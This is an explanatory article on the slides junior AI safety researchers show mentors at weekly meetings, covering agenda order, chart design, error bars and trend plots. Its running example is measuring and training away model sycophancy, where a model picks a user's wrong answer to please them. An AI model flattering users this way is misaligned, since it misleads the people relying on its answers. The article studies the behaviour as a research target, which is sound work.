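# How to present weekly research results to a mentor: the advice of Chua, Hughes, Perez and Evans

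## The post, its authors and the meeting it was written for

*Tips On Empirical Research Slides* is a short guide to the slides that a junior AI safety researcher brings to a weekly meeting with a mentor, the senior researcher who supervises the project. James Chua, John Hughes, Ethan Perez and Owain Evans published it in early January 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post. Speaking for the group, Chua and Hughes say that they work under Evans and Perez respectively, that they are former mentees of MATS, a fellowship for newcomers to the field, and that they "weren't good at making research slides at first".

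All four work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and write for people who run similar experiments. In a typical experiment, a researcher sends a model a few hundred prompts (the text given to the model) and counts how often it behaves in some way. The guide's running example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs instead of true ones. One way to measure it is to ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. The plain question is the baseline, a simple condition to compare the result against. If the model picks B 40% of the time both with and without the remark, the remark has made no difference.

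Sycophancy was a familiar subject for these authors. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), including Perez, found that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and Chua and Hughes use an example from that work in one of their slides. In Chua's MATS project, which dealt with the same weakness, Chua, Rees and colleagues trained the model GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason the same way whether or not the prompt pushed it towards a particular answer. Training against one such bias cut the rate of biased reasoning by 86% on tasks left out of the training, and by an average of 37% on other kinds of bias that the training had not covered.

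Figures like these are hard to follow without context. An 86% cut would take a model from, say, 50 biased answers in 100 to 7, but to interpret that, a listener has to know which bias the team trained on, which tasks it kept out of training and how the untrained model did. A mentor with several other projects can easily forget all of that from one week to the next.

The authors knew one another's work well. Hughes was a machine learning engineer at the speech recognition company Speechmatics before he joined MATS in the summer of 2023, with Perez as his mentor. According to MATS's *John Hughes* page, he was still working with Perez long afterwards. He was an independent researcher when the guide came out and is now at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, where Perez leads a safety team. Evans runs Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and has mentored more than 30 junior researchers.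 All four co-wrote *Looking Inward*, a paper about whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection. ML Anthology's *Chua, James* page lists it under the 2025 ICLR conference.

### MATS and the weekly hour

MATS stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. It pairs new researchers with experienced ones, who mentor them for about twelve weeks. It has called these mentees both "scholars" and "fellows". The program has grown a lot since Hughes attended. In 2026 it moved to three fellowships a year, and it counted 631 alumni when it opened applications for the cohort starting in January 2027. Applicants choose among "streams", each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors.

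According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow should expect at least one hour a week with the mentor, plus messages on Slack. Over twelve 40-hour weeks, the minimum meeting time comes to 12 of 480 hours, or 2.5%. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help with planning and stalled work. But the mentor usually knows the research area best, and much of what the mentor contributes has to fit into that weekly hour.

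Some streams offer more than the minimum. Evans's stream offers one to two hours of one-to-one meetings a week, according to MATS's *Truthful AI* page. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind explains on MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page that he schedules one hour a week in a group and fairly often adds unscheduled meetings. Another Google DeepMind mentor in MATS's empirical track proposes 30 minutes to an hour. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, offers at least an hour, and two or three hours are "not uncommon", according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page.

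Turner and Cloud, who run a stream called Team Shard, advertised that every mentee would get about 45 minutes a week with each of them. They contrasted this with "a half-hour call with a remote mentor once a week", which suggests that they expected applicants to find such arrangements elsewhere. On a later version of the page, on Turner's own site, only Turner holds the weekly 45-minute meetings, and Cloud's are sporadic.

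Attendance varies too. In Evans's one-to-ones, the mentee presents only to him. In the Anthropic stream, where Perez is a mentor, the people on a project meet weekly with a primary mentor, who makes the main decisions about its milestones, and co-mentors join as needed. According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, the primary mentor is whoever pitched the project. That person can be relied on to remember why the project exists, but may not remember where it stood the week before. A co-mentor who attends every few weeks may never have heard about that week's progress.

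MATS doesn't publish how many projects each mentor follows, but its cohort sizes give a rough idea. The summer 2023 cohort, which included Hughes, had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, or four scholars per mentor. By summer 2024 there were about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, according to MATS's *Jiaxin Wen* page. For summer 2026, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor.

Dividing fellows by mentors understates the load when mentors share a project, because each of them has to keep up with it. Many mentors also have full-time research jobs, and Perez has a team of his own. Still, the averages matter for how widely the advice applies, because Chua and Hughes assume that the mentor "manages multiple projects and people" and needs reminding. This was plainly true of the mentors they had, but it will be less true of someone who takes on a single fellow.

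There is some evidence that mentors' lack of time does harm. When MATS surveyed its alumni, 72% rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value. Mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience. A mentee cannot change a mentor's inexperience and can do little about the mentor's schedule, but has more control over how the available hour is spent.

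### What Perez had already asked for

Much of the guide draws on an earlier post by Perez, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, published in February 2024. In it he lists what he looks for in collaborators and gives each quality a rough weight. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, of which 45 points are for speed of implementation and 25 for the ability to make things work at all. Driving the direction of the project counts for 20%, communicating ideas clearly for 5%, and other qualities, such as being a good teammate, for the last 5%. Perez says the weights apply only to his own kind of work, highly experimental research on language models, and vary with a person's role and seniority.

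The 5% looks small as the basis for an entire guide to slides because it covers only whether plots, messages and presentations are easy to understand. Other skills that a mentee needs in the meeting are counted elsewhere in the list. Proposing good next steps comes under driving the direction, and choosing which results to discuss comes under speed of implementation. Perez's reason for putting the choice of results there explains a good deal about the slides.

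Perez wants mentees to run so many experiments that a weekly meeting of 30 or even 60 minutes feels too short to discuss them all. He advises keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that the mentee can run one overnight, read the result in the morning and set up the next. One such loop produces five results in a working week, and three run in parallel produce fifteen. A 60-minute meeting would then allow four minutes for each result, leaving no time to decide what to do next.

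Most of the results have to be left out, and the mentee is better placed than the mentor to choose which. The mentee has already seen all fifteen results, whereas the mentor would have to look through them first, and an hour is too short for that. Perez similarly leaves the choice of topics to the people who run the experiments because they have the most context. He sometimes brings specific questions, but by default he brings none. If the mentee chooses badly, the hour may go to the wrong result without anyone else in the room knowing there was a better one.

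Perez partly guards against this by asking for a Slack update after roughly every full day of work, covering what the mentee did last, what comes next and what is in the way. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, a companion guide by Hughes and Perez dated 20 January 2025, describes the same habit, along with short daily meetings among close collaborators. A mentor who skims the updates can catch a wasted week before it is over. Without them, Perez would give feedback mainly at the weekly meeting. He warns, however, that he may miss messages or take up to seven days to answer.

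The preference for slides is also in the 2024 text, where Perez asks mentees to present results as a slideshow by default, with every plot, table and passage of text that they want to discuss. He argues that this reduces the time spent looking for results during the meeting and keeps attention on the points where the mentee wants feedback. He also finds slides much easier to pay attention to than talk alone or a document with a lot of text. The first two benefits do not obviously require slides, since a short document with the right plots in the right order would save the same time. Slides mostly add the third benefit, by limiting how much a listener has to take in at once, and there Perez is reporting on his own attention. He concedes that this "probably varies a little by supervisor" and that a document of results can be fine. A few lines later, he even suggests putting the plots and tables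 for a meeting in a Notion page or a Google Doc.

Other mentors work differently. One stream in the summer 2026 cohort, on methods for keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, held hour-long weekly meetings "for going through your research log", according to MATS. A research log is a running record of experiments, closer to the text-heavy document that Perez finds tiring than to a set of slides. It takes less work to prepare because the mentee keeps one anyway, and it lets the mentor and mentee choose more of what to discuss during the meeting. A mentee who brought polished slides to that stream might be doing extra work that the mentor hadn't requested.

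### The kind of evidence the guide offers

Chua and Hughes offer their judgement as practitioners. For most of the habits they recommend, they give a reason in a sentence or two, usually about what a busy mentor can take in. They illustrate many of the habits with slides from their own projects and label two of these slides as negative examples in the captions. One has so many bar charts that the labels run diagonally. The other is a heatmap, a grid of coloured cells in which the viewer has to search along both axes to find a value. They deserve credit for showing their own bad slides, which lets readers judge for themselves whether the heatmap is tiring.

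Chua and Hughes report no log of the meetings and no count of minutes saved. The only measurement they give of the practice is Chua's recollection of how long the slides took to prepare. They also report no comparison group, such as mentees of the same mentors who talked through a document instead.

The lack of a comparison is the more serious gap. While Chua and Hughes were learning to make better slides, they were also gaining research experience and learning what Evans and Perez tend to ask. Any of these could have made their meetings go better, and they can't separate the effects in hindsight. The arrangement also worked out for both of them, since they kept collaborating with their mentors after the fellowship. Mentees who prepared careful slides and got little benefit would be less likely to write a guide.

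Two of the four authors, Perez and Evans, are themselves part of the audience for such presentations. The guide's warning that mentors with several meetings a day lack the energy for a complicated chart is therefore close to first-hand testimony from Perez, who had already stated a preference for slides in his own text the year before. This is decent evidence of what Perez and Evans want to see, and it probably applies to other mentors who follow several projects and judge mostly numerical results. It is weaker evidence for a mentor who spends two or three hours a week with one mentee on a mathematical argument, since that mentor may remember where they left off and prefer a whiteboard.

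## Ordering the meeting so that the mentor can steer

### The summary slide

Opening the meeting with a results chart can easily waste the first ten minutes, because a mentor who has forgotten the details of the experiment has to ask for them before giving any advice. Perez admits in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* that he has often forgotten the specifics of the experiment he last discussed.

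Chua and Hughes begin with a summary slide. On it, the mentee recaps the takeaways and next steps from the last meeting, states how the week's experiment turned out, and lists what to discuss, with a simple plot if there is room. The recap explains why the mentee ran this experiment rather than another. The slide also lets the mentor skip familiar material. A mentor who remembers how the team made the training data can say so, and one who has already read the results can ask to talk about something else.

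Chua and Hughes want the mentee to state plainly whether the experiment worked, because the answer changes what the mentor should do. Suppose a mentee has trained a model to resist users' suggestions, and the share of questions on which it picks the user's wrong answer falls from 60% to 20%. The mentor should now look for ways the result could be misleading. One sanity check is whether the model still picks the suggested answer when the user is right, since a model that had merely learned to contradict people would also score well. A control would be a second model trained on the same amount of unrelated text. If the result passes both tests, the mentor can suggest extensions, such as testing another kind of bias. But if the rate had fallen only to 58%, the mentor should instead help debug, by looking for better training data or rewording the prompts.

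Some experiments neither clearly work nor clearly fail. A fall from 60% to 50% on 50 questions could easily be luck, and a mentee who labels it "worked" may lead the mentor to discuss extensions too early. "Unclear, needs more questions" is a good outcome to put on the slide. It should be easier to write for a mentee who shares Perez's view that every experiment is a win if the team learns from it.

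A commenter on Chua and Hughes's post suggested also stating whether the meeting is meant to inform the mentor or to get advice on something specific or broad. This takes one line and seems worth including. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *How to Walk Into Your PhD Meeting*, moves the recap out of the meeting by asking students to send five to ten bullet points the day before, so that the supervisor has already thought about the problems. This is better than a slide if the supervisor reads it, but a slide is safer with a mentor like Perez, who warns that he may miss messages.

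### An agenda with minutes on it

Presenting the week in chronological order can put Monday's minor check ahead of Thursday's main result. Chua and Hughes instead list the topics by priority, with the number of slides and minutes for each. The mentor can then judge whether there is time to dig into a detail or whether important material is still to come. Perez thinks preparing an agenda can take as little as five to ten minutes, or up to an hour if it involves plotting and there is a lot to cover.

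The order matters because groups tend to spend too long on whatever comes up early. Perez says this happens because people feel at the start that there is plenty of time. Rogelberg reports in *What the Science Says about Meeting Agendas May Surprise You…* that research on workplace meetings has also found that early items get a disproportionate share of time and attention, whatever their importance.

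Here is an invented agenda for a 45-minute meeting about the sycophancy project, with the effect of a 15-minute overrun on the first topic.

| Topic | Slides | Planned minutes | Minutes after the overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and main training result | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| Does the effect carry over to other biases? | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Current story of the paper | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Next steps, questions and requests | 1 | 12 | 0 |

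If the group keeps to the planned order after the overrun, the second topic ends at minute 42. This leaves half the planned time for the paper and none for the next steps, so the mentee starts another week of work on a plan that the mentor has not seen.

The extra 15 minutes may still have been worthwhile. If the mentor has found a flaw in the training result, it no longer matters much whether the effect carries over, and the group can drop the second topic. That leaves three minutes for the paper and the full 12 for next steps. But somebody has to make this choice at minute 30, and without planned times the group probably won't notice the problem until minute 42. In a group meeting where three mentees share an hour equally, the same overrun takes 15 of somebody else's 20 minutes, which is why Chua and Hughes advise mentees to agree on the split beforehand.

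Chua and Hughes want the most important things first, but they also want the meeting to end with next steps, which are arguably the most important part and the most likely to be cut short if the meeting overruns. Perez's advice to propose next steps immediately after showing a result partly solves this problem. Another option is to reserve the last ten minutes for next steps, even if other items are unfinished. Rostami-Tabar's recommended order has a similar weakness, since the student goes through the facts, the findings and the obstacles before reaching the hardest question. That may take a few minutes if the supervisor has read the bullet points, but it could take most of the meeting otherwise.

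Rogelberg reports that agendas alone do little to improve meetings, and cites an estimate that people reuse half of them from one meeting to the next. A list of this week's results is harder to reuse than a generic agenda such as "results, discussion, next steps". He suggests writing each item as a question, as in the second row of the table, so that the group can tell when it has finished. This is his opinion rather than a research finding, but it is easy to try.

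### Which of ten setups to show

Chua and Hughes show the best experimental setup first, or the one the mentor would find most interesting, and move the rest to backup slides at the end, which the mentee opens only if a question calls for them. A mentee who has worked hard on ten setups will be tempted to show them all, but Chua and Hughes say that once the mentee has something better, there is often no need to discuss a setup that failed. The backup slides can also hold new results and plots that nobody has had time to tidy.

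Other supervisors worry about the opposite habit of filtering out failures before a meeting. Rostami-Tabar calls this "the most common mistake", because a supervisor is most useful when they can see the full picture. In *Why Have Meetings* (2024), a faculty adviser to PhD students writes that good news doesn't really help the adviser to help the student, and that being stuck is often the best reason to meet. By that standard, a mentee who shows one success and leaves out nine failures spends the meeting on the work that least needs the mentor's help.

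Picking the best setup also exaggerates the result on the slide. Suppose the mentee tests ten prompts, each on a different set of 100 questions, and none of them changes the true sycophancy rate of 50%. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest will be about 42% on average. A mentor who sees only that result will think the prompt cut sycophancy by eight points.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in public rankings of AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the top score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4. Choosing the best of several results for a slide has the same effect, whatever the mentee's motives.

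Backup slides only partly solve this. They let the mentee quickly answer a mentor who asks what else was tried, but a mentor who believes there was only one setup has no reason to ask. The simplest fix is a line on the main slide, such as "best of ten prompts, no effect from the other nine". If the failed attempts were training settings that worked slightly less well, that line is enough, because the mentor loses little by not seeing the details. If they were different wordings of the same question, the effect may depend on one lucky wording, and the failures should appear next to the success.

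Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS scholars (MATS, *Summer 2026*), warns in *My Research Process* (2025) that it is easy to cherry-pick without meaning to, and recommends that researchers choose their case studies at random. Rerunning the best of ten prompts on new questions would serve the same purpose, since a lucky prompt would probably fall back towards 50%. As a more general safeguard, Perez asks collaborators to book a one-to-one with him every four weeks, even if they have nothing to discuss, to catch problems that nobody thought to raise in the group.

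### A list for the mentor to rank

Chua and Hughes have the mentee propose the next steps and ask whether the priorities are right. Many meetings instead end with the mentee asking what to do next, which leaves the most open-ended task to the mentor, who knows less about the week's work. Requests for resources, such as more computing power, go with the proposed next steps. Perez also wants a list of questions the mentee would like input on.

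His argument for the list is that people find it easier to rank proposals than to invent them, especially when they have less context than the person asking. To invent a good next experiment on sycophancy, the mentor would have to know which prompts the mentee has already tried, what data is available and which of the model's answers looked odd. Suppose the mentee instead offers three options: rerun the best prompt on 500 new questions, train on more data, or test a second model. To rank these, the mentor mostly needs to judge what would make the result believable, and experience helps a lot with that. The mentee also gets practice at proposing next steps. Perez's ideal collaborator proposes better steps than he would have, and he does little more than approve them.

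Nanda similarly counts better prioritisation among the main things he adds as a mentor, and recommends a written plan to draw out a mentor's advice. He also tells mentees to feel free to deviate from that advice, because they know far more about their specific problem. Research on business ideas offers a loose parallel. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Group Dynamics May Be Killing Innovation*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich favour having people think alone before they discuss their ideas together.

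However, a ranking can be easy to give and still be unreliable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score research proposals written by an AI model. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues who had scored the same pair agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Afterwards, agreement with colleagues outside the discussion was 68% for judgements held with strong confidence, but agreement across all confidence levels had not improved, at 49%.

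A mentor should do better than this on a project they know, and choosing next week's experiment is a smaller judgement than choosing between whole proposals. The study also measured agreement, and researchers can agree and be wrong. Still, the result is a good reason to ask how strongly the mentor holds a ranking, and why. A firm "run the control first" deserves a lot of weight. If the mentor has no strong preference between two options, the mentee should probably decide, because they have more context.

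A list can also narrow the discussion, because a mentor ranking three options may not think of a fourth. The order of the options may also influence the mentor's choice. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* examined randomly ordered rounds of project selection at a professional service firm and found that the sequence affected which projects the panels selected. It would be sensible for the mentee to explain the order of the list and ask what is missing.

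Rostami-Tabar adds a step that Chua and Hughes leave out. Before the meeting ends, the student states the decisions aloud, because students and supervisors routinely leave with different ideas of what they agreed. The student can then copy those decisions onto next week's summary slide.

### One deck and one current story

Chua and Hughes keep one deck for the whole project, behind a single link, and add the newest slides at the front. With a separate file for every meeting, a chart from three weeks ago is hard to find. Albert (2023) likewise replaced separate agendas for one-to-one and small-group meetings with a running document that has the latest meeting at the top. At nine slides a week, as in the invented agenda, a twelve-week project would produce 108 slides, and if the newest came last, the mentor would have to scroll past 99 to reach the final week's. Because the end of the deck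 holds the first week's slides, backup slides have to go at the end of each week's batch.

The deck contains only what the mentee chose to show. Many of the teams around Hughes and Perez keep a fuller record in a Notion table, with a row for each experiment listing its name, tags, people involved, last update and whether it is finished. Each row has its own page, where the team adds figures and thoughts as they work. These pages can be messy as long as close collaborators can follow them. The teams refer to them when writing slides and, later, the paper. The table also helps with the problem of the ten setups, because a collaborator can see all ten even if nine never reached a slide.

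Chua and Hughes also recommend slides on the current story of the paper, meaning the claim the authors expect to make and how they will frame it. They find that researchers often leave this too late. In week four, the story of the sycophancy project might be that training against one bias makes a model more truthful in general. If the mentee finds in week six that the effect doesn't carry over to other biases, the paper needs either a narrower claim or an explanation of the failure. Each calls for different experiments, which there is still time to run in week six. Perez estimates that a paper takes two to four weeks or more to write (four weeks is a third of a twelve-week fellowship), partly because authors discover missing experiments along the way.

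The adviser in *Why Have Meetings* sets aside at least 10 to 15 minutes of every meeting for long-term goals, because most students otherwise consider them only when they have to, when changing course is harder. The six minutes in the invented agenda may be too few. But an early story is risky because it can influence which results seem worth showing. Nanda warns researchers against choosing a narrative because it looks good. A researcher can guard against this by writing on the same slide which result would prove the story wrong.

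## Showing a result so that the mentor can check it

A mentor can judge whether a result supports the paper's story only if the slide shows how the mentee got that result. Chua and Hughes put prompts and error bars on their slides because they want people in the meeting to criticise the experiment, and because the presenter's own conclusions "might be wrong". A slide that reads only "training reduced sycophancy" gives the mentor nothing to check. Perez argues in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* that concrete plots and tables help supervisors notice things they would miss in a spoken summary. He adds that leaving out one or two details of how an experiment worked often makes its result impossible to interpret.

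### The chart

The mentee puts the prompt beside the plot because it shows how they measured the plotted values. Suppose a chart shows that a model picks the user's wrong answer on half the questions. If the user in the prompt is only guessing, that looks like sycophancy. If the user claims to have checked with a professor, the model may be relying on a better-informed source. A mentor who reads the prompt can raise this at once. The mentee can shorten a long prompt and put the full version at the back.

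Most of the other chart rules save the viewer effort. The axis label should name the metric and show which direction is better, since a taller bar is better for accuracy but worse for sycophancy. Chua and Hughes print the values on the bars, such as 51.4% and 41.6% in one example, so viewers don't have to read them off the axis. They make the plot as large as possible, partly because video calls can blur small text. They also avoid wordy slides, which usually mean the presenter is covering too many ideas at once.

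They suggest using at most three to five colours on a bar chart and at most three types of model on a slide. A typical chart needs only three bars: the model before the intervention, a control, and the model after it. A commenter on the post thought more than three bars or colours was fine. What the bars stand for probably matters more than their number. Six bars showing increasing amounts of training data are easy to follow in a single colour, but if they show six unrelated training methods, the viewer has to keep checking the legend.

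The same commenter recommended full-sentence titles, since viewers learn little from a noun such as "Summary". "Training cut sycophancy by ten points" is a better title than "Sycophancy results" because the mentor can compare that specific claim with the chart.

The commenter also advised using horizontal bars, so that the labels run in the same direction as the bars. This would fix the diagonal labels on the negative example with too many bar charts. But the slide would still lack a clear message, and Chua and Hughes would move it to the backup slides.

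Their other negative example is a heatmap, and they would condense its main results into a bar chart. This works well when the conclusion depends on a few cells or a simple average. Suppose a mentee trains eight models, each against a different bias, and tests every model on all eight biases. If training helps only with the targeted bias, two bars are enough, one for the average on the targeted bias and one for the average on the other seven. But if training against any of three related biases also helps with the other two, those averages would hide the pattern, while a heatmap of all 64 cells would show it as a block.

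A heatmap is still the right chart when the finding is a pattern across rows and columns, like this one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a Python package that draws a heatmap when the user compares every combination of two factors, such as prompts and models. The commenter's idea of colouring results by statistical significance would help here, because cells that differ only by chance would stay pale.

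### What an error bar covers

An error bar gives the mentor an idea of how much of a result could be luck. By a count that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 published papers on AI benchmarks report any statistics at all. For a percentage, Chua and Hughes use the standard error, an estimate of how much the figure would vary from sample to sample:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the measured proportion and N is the number of samples. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. If a researcher repeated the experiment many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. Miller (2024) gives the same formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and treats the questions as independent random draws from a much larger pool.

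Suppose the 51.4% and 41.6% are sycophancy rates that the mentee measured before and after training, on separate sets of questions of equal size. The standard error of the difference is then √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

| Questions per bar | Interval before training | Interval after training | Drop of 9.8 points, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.6% to 61.2% | 31.9% to 51.3% | ±13.8 |
| 300 | 45.7% to 57.1% | 36.0% to 47.2% | ±7.9 |
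| 1,000 | 48.3% to 54.5% | 38.5% to 44.7% | ±4.4 |

With 100 questions per bar, the margin of error on the drop is larger than the drop itself, so the training may have done nothing. With 300, the interval for the drop runs from 1.9 to 17.7 points, which excludes zero, but the two error bars still overlap, so a mentor who judged by the overlap would wrongly dismiss the result. The bars stop overlapping only when the drop exceeds the sum of their margins, which is 11.2 points here. The margin on the drop is only 7.9 points, because the two measurements are unlikely to both be off by their full margins in opposite directions. At these rates, the interval for the drop excludes zero from about 200 questions per bar, while the bars overlap until nearly 400.

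The commenter therefore wanted the error bar on the difference instead of on each number. Arawjo likewise writes that reading overlapping error bars by eye "does not answer the question" of which condition is best. A mentee can keep the familiar bars and write "down 9.8 points, ±7.9" above them.

The margin usually shrinks when both models answer the same questions, as they often do in a weekly experiment. Some questions lead almost any model to agree with the user, and comparing the models question by question removes that shared effect. In Miller's formula, the squared standard error of the difference becomes SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. With 100 shared questions and a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls from 13.8 to 9.7 points with no extra questions. The interval around the 9.8-point drop would then just exclude zero, which is too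 close to rely on.

The simplest remedy is to test on more questions. Perez recommends at least 300 examples for clean trends and considers 1,000 fairly safe. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 970 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time.

### Where the formula fails

The formula can give nonsensical results for small samples. If a model gets 10 out of 10 questions right, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the error bar, even though ten questions are too few to be certain of the model's accuracy. If it gets 9 right, the interval extends to 109%.

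The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the measured one. For 10 out of 10, the interval runs from about 72% to 100%. A model with a true rate of 72% has a standard error of about 14 points on ten questions, and 1.96 times that is about 28 points, the distance from 72% to a perfect score.

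In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual formula on simulated data where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which take a few lines of Python. For a weekly meeting, missing the true value one time in 13 instead of one in 20 hardly matters. Switching intervals is much more worthwhile with ten or twenty questions, or when the rate is close to 0% or 100%.

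Arawjo's later simulations also support using the Wilson interval for a single percentage based on 15 to 100 questions. They are evidence against using the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For yes-or-no results on shared questions, Arawjo found that an interval devised by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions. A mentee with ten samples might do better to write "10 out of 10" on the slide and show some of the answers.

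No version of the formula helps if the questions are close copies of one another. For example, a mentee might write ten sycophancy questions and have a model produce ten variants of each. Qiu (2026) examined this problem with school maths questions in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The usual intervals stayed about the same width, so in the second case only about half of them contained the right score. Qiu put the correlation between variants of a template at 0.74. Ten variants per template therefore multiply the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, so the 100 problems give only about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The mentee should write more questions and use fewer variants of each.

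Chua and Hughes call their formula a heuristic because it also leaves out random seeds and variations in the prompt. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the training data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe training models to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they built five more training sets. Only then did they train one configuration three times, changing nothing but the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. This was larger than any difference they had been interpreting, and the sampling error was only ±3.4 points.

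They calculated that they would need about 11 training runs per condition to detect their largest effect reliably. Few mentees can do that many, but they can run two or three seeds and plot each as a separate dot. This is a weak check, because if one run in three goes badly, as happened here, there is a 44% chance that neither of two runs will show the problem.

Scores can also change without retraining, because a model's output is often partly random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeated runs of the same model, with the worst instability on maths tests of 30 or 40 questions. They advise averaging at least ten runs. Averaging makes the score steadier but doesn't add questions, so N should stay at 30 for a 30-question test.

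Rewording the prompt can have an even larger effect. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave the model Gemma-2 the same multiple-choice questions in 12 prompt templates, and its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%. Most of this variation came from the scoring. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. So a mentee whose result depends on the wording should read some raw answers before attributing the variation to the model. A judge model also makes errors, and Arawjo recommends correcting its scores with a random sample of human ones.

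### Backup slides for predictable questions

Mentors tend to repeat some questions, such as what exactly the metric measures, and the mentee can keep the answers in the backup slides. A mentor who has forgotten what the metric means, or a collaborator who is new to the call, will probably learn more from an example than from a definition. Chua and Hughes show a sycophantic exchange and, on another slide, draw a red box around the user's wrong reasoning and add an arrow with the takeaway. Another reason to show real prompts and outputs, according to the commenter, is that people find it harder to fool themselves when they look at real data.

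Chua and Hughes also advise mentees to think of simple baselines that would invalidate the result, and to prepare slides on them. In the sycophancy project, the mentee could add one sentence to the prompt telling the untrained model to ignore the user's opinion. If that lowers the rate to 40%, there is little reason to train a model to reach 41.6%. The training may also have damaged the model. A model that guessed at random among four options would pick the user's answer only 25% of the time and look much less sycophantic. A slide with the trained model's accuracy on the plain questions would show whether this had happened.

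When training fails, the mentor will want to see the prompts and responses in the training data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the loss curve, which tracks the model's error during training. If the loss barely fell, the model never learned the data, perhaps because of a bug or a poor learning rate. If the loss fell but the sycophancy remained, the problem is more likely to be in the data.

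The mentor may also ask whether the mentee has tried more data. A chart with two bars, one for 1,000 training examples and one for 20,000, is enough to start with. If the sycophancy rates are 50% and 49%, twenty times the data has made little difference, and the mentee should probably change the data instead of collecting more. If they are 50% and 40%, it is worth training on intermediate amounts and plotting the full curve.

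### Looking for a straight line

A curve that appears to level off may be following a regular trend. Chua and Hughes suggest trying logarithmic scales on both axes, so that equal distances stand for equal ratios, and plotting −log(accuracy) instead of accuracy. The following invented example uses natural logarithms.

| Training examples | Accuracy | −log(accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
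| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

Each tenfold increase in data halves −log(accuracy), even though the gain in accuracy shrinks from 21 points to 13. This relationship is a power law, so it forms a straight line on these axes. If the trend continued, a million examples would bring −log(accuracy) down to about 0.087, an accuracy of 92%. The mentor could then decide whether eight more points are worth ten times the data.

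Perez gives an example from work on best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that tries many versions of a harmful request until a model complies. He and his co-authors saw the power law only when they plotted −log(attack success rate) on log-log axes. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the same pattern in how often a model solves a task within a given number of attempts.

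There is also good evidence for the pattern in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that −log(accuracy) followed a power law in computing power on twelve benchmarks. Their fitted lines predicted accuracy to within about two points on average for models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power. A mentee who trains an existing model on a few thousand examples has less reason to expect such a neat trend.

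Krajewski and colleagues first correct multiple-choice scores for lucky guesses. With four options, they subtract 0.25 from the accuracy and divide the result by 0.75. The invented accuracies become 0.33, 0.61 and 0.79, and −log(accuracy) becomes 1.10, 0.49 and 0.24, which no longer halves exactly.

Three points are also very few for a forecast. If the accuracy of 0.84 came from 300 questions, its error bar would run from about 0.80 to 0.88, and −log(accuracy) could be between roughly 0.13 and 0.22. The original line predicts an accuracy of about 0.78 at 30,000 examples, so the mentee can test it with one more run before anyone pays for a million examples.

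## Whether the preparation pays, and what later researchers did

According to Chua and Hughes, Chua at first spent one to two days a week making slides with prompts, error bars, baselines and backup material, which is 20 to 40% of a five-day week. With practice this fell to half a day, or 10%. They don't say how many weeks the improvement took. If a mentee on a twelve-week fellowship needed a day and a half in each of the first four weeks and half a day in each of the other eight, slides would take 10 of the 60 working days.

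### An hour of preparation against five minutes of listening

The commenter who recommended horizontal bars and full-sentence titles also thought "crummy slides" were fine, and advised against spending an hour to save the audience five minutes. If each listener saves five minutes, it takes twelve listeners to make up for the hour, assuming their time is worth as much as the presenter's. If the mentor is the only listener at a weekly meeting, the mentor's time has to be worth twelve times the mentee's. Two other mentees would save ten minutes between them, so the mentor's time would still have to be worth ten times as much.

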